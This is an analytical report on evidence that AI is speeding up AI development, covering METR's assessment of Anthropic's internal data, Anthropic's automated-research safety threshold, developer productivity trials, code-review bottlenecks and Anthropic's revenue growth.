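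| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4 |

The lag was longer in 2026 than in 2024, which fits the idea that the leaders' growing budgets gave them an advantage. The evidence is weak because a three-point error in a score can change the lag by two or three months. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had nearly closed, but on the ECI, Kimi K3 was still about 5 points behind in July 2026, a gap of roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

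Some of the benefits of one company's spending appear in its competitors' scores, so a short lag does not mean that the leaders wasted their money. DeepSeek could aim for o1's abilities because OpenAI had already shown that they were possible, and a developer that uses distillation relies on a better model that someone else paid for. Comparisons between companies miss these benefits, so they can make money look less important to the field's progress than it was.

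## Internal company data on AI speeding up AI research

AI companies hold records that public benchmarks cannot replace, including the scores of unreleased models and the amount of research that AI agents do. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine such records. METR published its assessment on 5 November and called its access unprecedented.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

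Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. The list, which thezvi quotes from METR's summary, includes the scores of unreleased models, the efficiency of different stages of training, compute figures, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also shared records that credit progress to particular employees. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics.

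METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR's comparison that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

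Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. It also rests on evidence besides the AECI, and members of METR's team disagreed about how to read that evidence.

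METR repeated the AECI analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave around two. But the full range was 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. At 1.1 the acceleration almost disappears, so the choice of method can matter more than the statistical noise that the confidence interval describes.

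### Why the public index shows a straight line

Epoch AI's public index rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no new change in pace in October 2025. This result and METR's can both be right, because Epoch AI's trend is based on the best model from any company, while METR's is based only on Anthropic's models.

A company that is behind can double its pace without changing the industry record until it takes the lead. Suppose the record rises by 14 points a year, and a company five points behind starts improving by 29 points a year. The company takes four months to catch up, and until then the record keeps rising at 14 points a year.

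The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds from public scores that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024 and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The frontier therefore sped up only once, even though both companies' models began to improve faster.

The public scores leave the date of Anthropic's change uncertain. If its pace had doubled from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, and its public models had kept up, its best score would have risen by about 22 points in the year to April 2026. In Epoch AI's data it rose by 14.1. It then jumped from 155.9 to 162.5 on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. (The two indices may not use exactly the same scale, so this comparison is rough.)

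METR could also include models that the public index lacked. The Indian Express describes three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models.

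As dprkay points out, two of the unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points more than public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Model 4 scored much better, so the steeper trend probably depends heavily on it.

Adding such models is fair only if every model is dated at the same stage. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months before release, a year of progress would appear to have taken nine months. The dating change alone would make the pace look 33% faster.

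### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Some of the rise since October 2025 may have been a single jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and suggests an unusually large increase in compute may explain the jump. Leaks had described a new class of Anthropic models larger than Opus. If compute is the explanation, later models should return to a slower pace, though possibly still faster than before.

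Toby Ord makes a similar objection to METR's result. Rodriguez reports that when he allows for a one-off jump from the larger training run, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as the old one. At that rate, Anthropic would have gained about 21 points in the year, so the jump would account for roughly eight of the 29 points. This fits the estimate in the title of Forecasting AI Futures' article, which is eight months of progress in two. The six extra months would equal between seven and eight points at the old rate.

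This explanation can be consistent with METR's confidence that training compute did not grow at a faster rate, because compute can grow steadily over several years while individual models use it unevenly. A company might train several models of about the same size, then use all the accumulated growth on one much larger model. Its scores would then jump even though its compute had stayed on trend.

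thezvi argues that the unreleased models do not fit a single step, so the jump does not seem to explain everything. dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's data quite well. The simplest alternatives to METR's account therefore reduce the acceleration but do not remove it.

Using models from all developers also lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the recent rise look too large. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the comparison with other companies would understate its recent progress.

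The first explanation could make a large difference. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was 20 points a year instead of 15, the acceleration would be 1.45 instead of 1.9. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic may simply have been catching up, but also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
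|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

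### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and without it the company would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speedup is only 1.4 times, AI accounts for 0.32 of the additional 0.4.

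METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes, including faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez, METR concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This reasoning works only if METR considered every important cause, and outsiders cannot check the evidence it used for most of these steps.

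METR got more direct evidence from interviews. One researcher said that people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked, and that this had uncovered very promising directions. Other employees described early signs of Claude doing research by itself in several parts of the training process. According to METR, most of the gain still comes from AI systems assisting people.

The timing also fits, since METR's break is in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing. If those causes started the acceleration and AI now accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution must have grown as theirs shrank. The AECI data are too noisy to show such a shift.

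nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, in which Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace had doubled in 2024 without much help from coding agents, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic might have had the same one-off gain a year later. This would explain why each company shows one break of about the same size.

METR's access to data on reinforcement learning and compute should have helped it test this idea, but the results are not public. Future scores could also help test it. If Anthropic's gain came from adopting a new training method, its pace should level off or fall as the method matures. If better models are speeding up work on their successors, the pace could keep rising, provided the returns to research are high enough to meet the feedback condition.

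Even if METR is right about AI, money still matters. Anthropic needs chips to run its AI agents, and METR's data included how much the company spent on running them. A larger budget can buy more research labour without hiring anyone, as long as the agents do useful work. The compute used to run agents could therefore have an effect even if training compute did not grow faster.

METR found no shortage of compute, data or possible improvements to algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

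### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

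The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord's objection by pointing out that the AECI was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it means that outsiders who accept a figure of 2 rather than 1.4 are relying partly on trust.

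There are some reasons to trust METR here. It relies on donations and took no payment for the assessment. thezvi also notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its researchers changed their minds because of the data. But METR depends on companies for access, and it worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected and analysed much of the data. As an outside team, it could miss a problem in how Anthropic measured its own progress.

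Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. Both motives are plausible, but they call for different solutions. Anthropic could let a second independent group examine the full report in confidence without revealing anything to its competitors.

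McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research that can be met in either of two ways (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two.

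The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity. A company could double its researchers' output and still improve its models much less than twice as fast if a shortage of compute held up their experiments.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by less than a factor of 2. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR examined the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Zinner reports that METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration.

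METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not. The data could not settle the question, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

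Anthropic's position changed over the following weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

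Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But the filing adds less evidence of acceleration than it may seem to, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had removed its forecasts from METR's assessment. A company that wants to prepare safeguards in time also has a good reason to announce a threshold before it is sure.

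Amodei then wrote in an essay of 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify that postponement because they never saw the original schedule.

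The 14-day wait should slow research only slightly, because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model. The wait could also let Anthropic compare how much its researchers achieve just before and just after they start using a new model, which would measure that model's effect more directly than a benchmark trend does. Two weeks may be too short to measure progress on large projects, though.

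### Staff estimates and counts of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR estimated. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure from a poll about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

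According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as a company-wide speedup. Trials have also shown that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

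The parts of a job that AI does not speed up also limit the overall gain. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast. If waiting for experiments takes up most of the remaining time, running more agents would hardly help.

The increase between polls may be more informative than either figure. If employees exaggerate by the same factor each time, a doubling in their answers would still reflect a real doubling. But different people may have answered each poll, and those who chose to use the newest model may have had the most to gain from it.

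Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would require Anthropic's AI tools to be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. The speedup would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the piece, a gain this large is very unlikely, but if it were real, AI progress should be much faster.

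Code counts are more objective but less connected to research. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The figures come from Anthropic, which had recently filed to sell shares, and no outsider has audited them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Engineers may merge more code because AI writes longer programs, or because they now build minor tools that would not have been worth their time before.

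Research also involves much more than writing code. If coding took up a third of the work and AI made it eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but it isn't enough to tell a doubling of progress from a much smaller change.

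Another weakness of using the share of code written by AI to measure acceleration is that it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 80% to 90% halves the part that people still write, which might be a large change or a trivial one depending on how difficult that part is. After that, the share can rise only a little, even if the models keep improving quickly.

Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's most difficult and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much models can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

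Such gains could directly speed up AI research if they carried over to Anthropic's own training runs. They probably carry over only in part, because engineers have already removed many of the inefficiencies from the code they use every day, which leaves a model less room for improvement than a test that starts from slow code.

### How much research AI systems lead

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude does from start to finish. Rodriguez reports that this share rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising the work. The estimate is more relevant to whether AI is speeding up research than a count of code, because it covers whole pieces of research.

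The share of projects led by agents still does not measure how much faster the research goes. An agent may take longer to lead a project than a person would, or may work on something that Anthropic would otherwise have skipped. People are also likely to hand over the easiest and most clearly defined projects first. If so, a quarter of the projects would involve less than a quarter of the difficulty, and the next quarter would be harder to automate.

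Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to thezvi. His extrapolation relies on data that cover only part of one year and start near zero. It also assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work agents have already taken over.

OpenAI's records show less dramatic results on real research tasks, and Naam uses them to argue that popular forecasts exaggerate both AI's current abilities and how fast they are growing. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. His critique therefore cannot directly refute METR's finding about Anthropic, but his data do help test whether benchmark gains carry over to work inside an AI company.

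His conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The table shows the time horizons from fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's success rates on its two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The fit uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Time horizon in March 2026 | Time horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
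| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

OpenAI's time horizon hardly grew at 80% success, as Naam found, but at 50% it grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend. The agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, while their reliability on short tasks seems to have improved little. However, the data contain no tasks shorter than two hours, so the 80% figures depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

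Which success rate matters depends on how researchers use the agents. An agent that succeeds half the time can save them many hours if they can check its results quickly and try again easily. But if an error is hard to spot and could ruin an expensive training run, even 80% may be too low. AI could therefore speed up the search for new ideas but help much less with the large training runs that use them.

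## Trials, adoption and revenue as checks on test scores

The people who use AI most inside Anthropic and OpenAI also build it, so their results may not apply to other users. Trials with outside programmers, records of software projects and company accounts can show whether better models help in ordinary work and whether customers keep paying for them.

If the gains on benchmarks are real, people should get more done with each new generation of models, and by a growing margin if progress is accelerating. If the gains were only hype, test scores would rise but users would finish no more work. They might still enjoy the tools, and companies might pay for a year of experiments before giving up.

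### METR's first trial

Early trials mostly gave people a set task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) used a trial of 96 Google engineers to estimate that AI features made them about 21% faster on one complex assignment, with a wide margin of error. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that set tasks are typically self-contained and need little knowledge of a particular project, so the results may not apply to real work.

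For METR's own trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, METR then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. It paid the programmers $150 an hour for 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

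The programmers had to define each job before the random draw. AI therefore could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces. METR calculated the effect as:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their jobs took by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. When measured, the jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

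The programmers estimated that AI saved them 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast as without it. They were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

The result applies to an unusual group. An expert who already knows which lines to change may spend more time explaining the job to a model and checking its answer than the model saves. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before it began. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible influences on the result and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They warn against concluding that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail in this one.

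### Why the follow-up was hard to run

A single trial measures how much AI helped at one time. To measure progress, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the raw results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
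| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If the estimates in the first two rows are right, programmers' speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, rose by about 45% between the trials. But both later intervals include zero effect, and only some of the original programmers took part again.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

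A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten is 26%.

It also became difficult for some programmers to report how long each job had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. One programmer finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI.

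*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data with assumptions that deliberately favour AI and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. This estimate still relies on the people and jobs that METR could observe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed programmers up materially, by more than the raw data suggest.

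The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become more useful, because people were turning down paid work. They may also have refused because working without AI had become unpleasant. One participant compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Participants in the first trial thought well of tools that had slowed them down, so people may prefer working with AI even when it doesn't make them faster.

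METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of AI's keenest users might refuse to join.

### What people believe about their own productivity

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI on the same tasks. When METR asked about the value of respondents' work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording.

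Speed can rise more than value because people take on work that was not worth doing before. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building a data display that would once have taken a week, but the display may hardly matter to the research.

Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so they did not expect the benefits to accelerate.

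Survey respondents recall a 1.3-fold gain from AI in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI. Both results could be right, since the two groups did different work. But if the respondents exaggerated as much as the people in the trial, by a factor of 1.5, their estimates of 1.3 and 2 would fall to about 0.9 and 1.3.

Other evidence also suggests exaggeration. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

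As with Anthropic's staff polls, the trend in these answers could be more reliable than any single figure. But respondents gave their answers for 2025 and 2026 in the same survey, so the 2025 figures depend on memory. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would remove that problem and show whether their forecasts were right.

### One company that tried to double its output

Records of actual work do not depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than average.

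Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed to the increase. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers' output in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

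The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR found in 2025 that AI slowed programmers down, since the programmers it studied worked on mature projects.

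The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use. To find out how much of this growth came from better models, he and colleagues tested for a jump in output after three major releases and after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. Output appeared to rise as much after the invented release as after the real ones. Researchers therefore cannot use records like these to separate the effect of better models from that of more practice, even with detailed data from inside one company.

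Reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests company-wide tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. AI tools did much of the reviewing that people no longer did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but some defects take longer to appear.

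Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

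Their main measure of coding activity is the commit, a saved set of related changes. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller on measures closer to the finished product.

| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
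|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The contrast between commits and releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents working alone cannot release software, so Demirer and colleagues did not calculate their effect on releases. For the other two kinds of tool, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

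Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, as people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, so the two are strong complements. If code and human effort matter equally at the start and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code would raise final output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

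The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find good ones. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be more valuable than in phone apps.

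AI can write a lot of code without raising programmers' average output much. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% seems to be an average that includes people who hardly use AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on adopters.

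The same bottlenecks make acceleration hard to detect. If models improved twice as fast but people reviewed code at the same speed, the number of software releases might hardly change. If companies then automated review, releases could jump even though models were improving no faster than before.

### Why adoption lags behind capability

A company can buy access to a new model on the day it comes out, but changing how people work takes longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their output only after about nine months of using AI. Firms that bought computers between the 1970s and 1990s also needed new skills and new ways of organising work before productivity rose.

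National statistics lag further because they average over every industry. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no trace of AI's benefits in these statistics. In March 2026, after statisticians revised the data sharply upward, he wrote that gains were beginning to show. The figures may be revised again.

Like the share of code written by AI, adoption is a poor measure of acceleration once it nears 100%. He and colleagues cite a 2025 report that 90% of developers already used AI.

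Many large companies also buy AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year. For a company that size, $100,000 may pay for little more than an experiment. Repeat spending is better evidence, because a company that learned nothing useful from the experiment would probably not spend more the next year.

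### Whether revenue growth has sped up

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, which is acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

But Todd points out that much of the acceleration in revenue growth came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

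Anthropic disclosed its financial figures as part of its share offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so annual growth rose from 9.4-fold in 2024 to 11.9-fold in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

The table combines later quarterly figures with the amended accounts reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and by Financial Express, in *Anthropic revised S-1*. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the other quarters.

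| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2.0bn | about 45% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | about 130% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | about 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up sharply in the first half of 2026, then returned to roughly its earlier rate. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, close to Todd's combined figure for 2025. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep its faster pace after catching up with OpenAI or slow to roughly OpenAI's rate. One quarter of data suggests a slowdown but is too little to settle the question.

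The slowdown could have several causes. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Even without them, revenue would have grown by only about 52%. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve more customers. It bought expensive short-term capacity during the quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

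Sales can also surge while models improve at a steady pace. A customer who needs an agent that can finish a whole afternoon's work will not buy one until a model can do it, and many customers with similar needs would then start buying at about the same time. The surge in early 2026 followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which many people saw as a large advance in coding, according to He and colleagues.

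An AI company's revenue may also grow much faster than its customers' output. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost of AI tools per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, from about $1.60 to $19. The extra spending may still have been worthwhile, since $19 is little compared with a programmer's pay.

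Reported revenue also depends on how companies count it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger than that of competitors who deduct more before reporting theirs. This affects comparisons between companies more than Anthropic's growth rate, if its method stays the same. Run rates can also mislead, as Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year.

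Even so, the revenue is hard to explain by hype alone. Financial Express reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If they had been disappointed, most would have cut their spending. Anthropic also made a 15% operating margin in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares and charges for employee donations, so it was not simply selling below cost.

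The revenue may be less secure than its growth suggests. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large customers have no long-term contract. Investors' enthusiasm is weaker evidence than sales. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that weeks earlier, some investors had cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

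### What each explanation predicts

Most of this evidence is better for testing for hype than for distinguishing accelerating progress from rapid but steady progress, because both would produce many of the same results.

| Observation | Steady progress predicts | Acceleration predicts | Hype alone predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved in repeated trials | Savings grow at a regular pace | Savings grow faster with each trial | No savings, despite higher test scores | 19% slower in early 2025, then 4% to 18% faster, with wide margins and only two trials |
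| Users' own estimates | Estimates rise | Estimates rise at an increasing rate | Large estimates with no measured gain | 1.3-fold in 2025, 2-fold in 2026 and an expected 2.5-fold in 2027, probably all too high |
| Output of people who adopt AI | Rises with better tools | Rises by a larger factor over each similar period | More code but no more finished work | 1.46-fold more pull requests at one company, and 30% more releases on GitHub |
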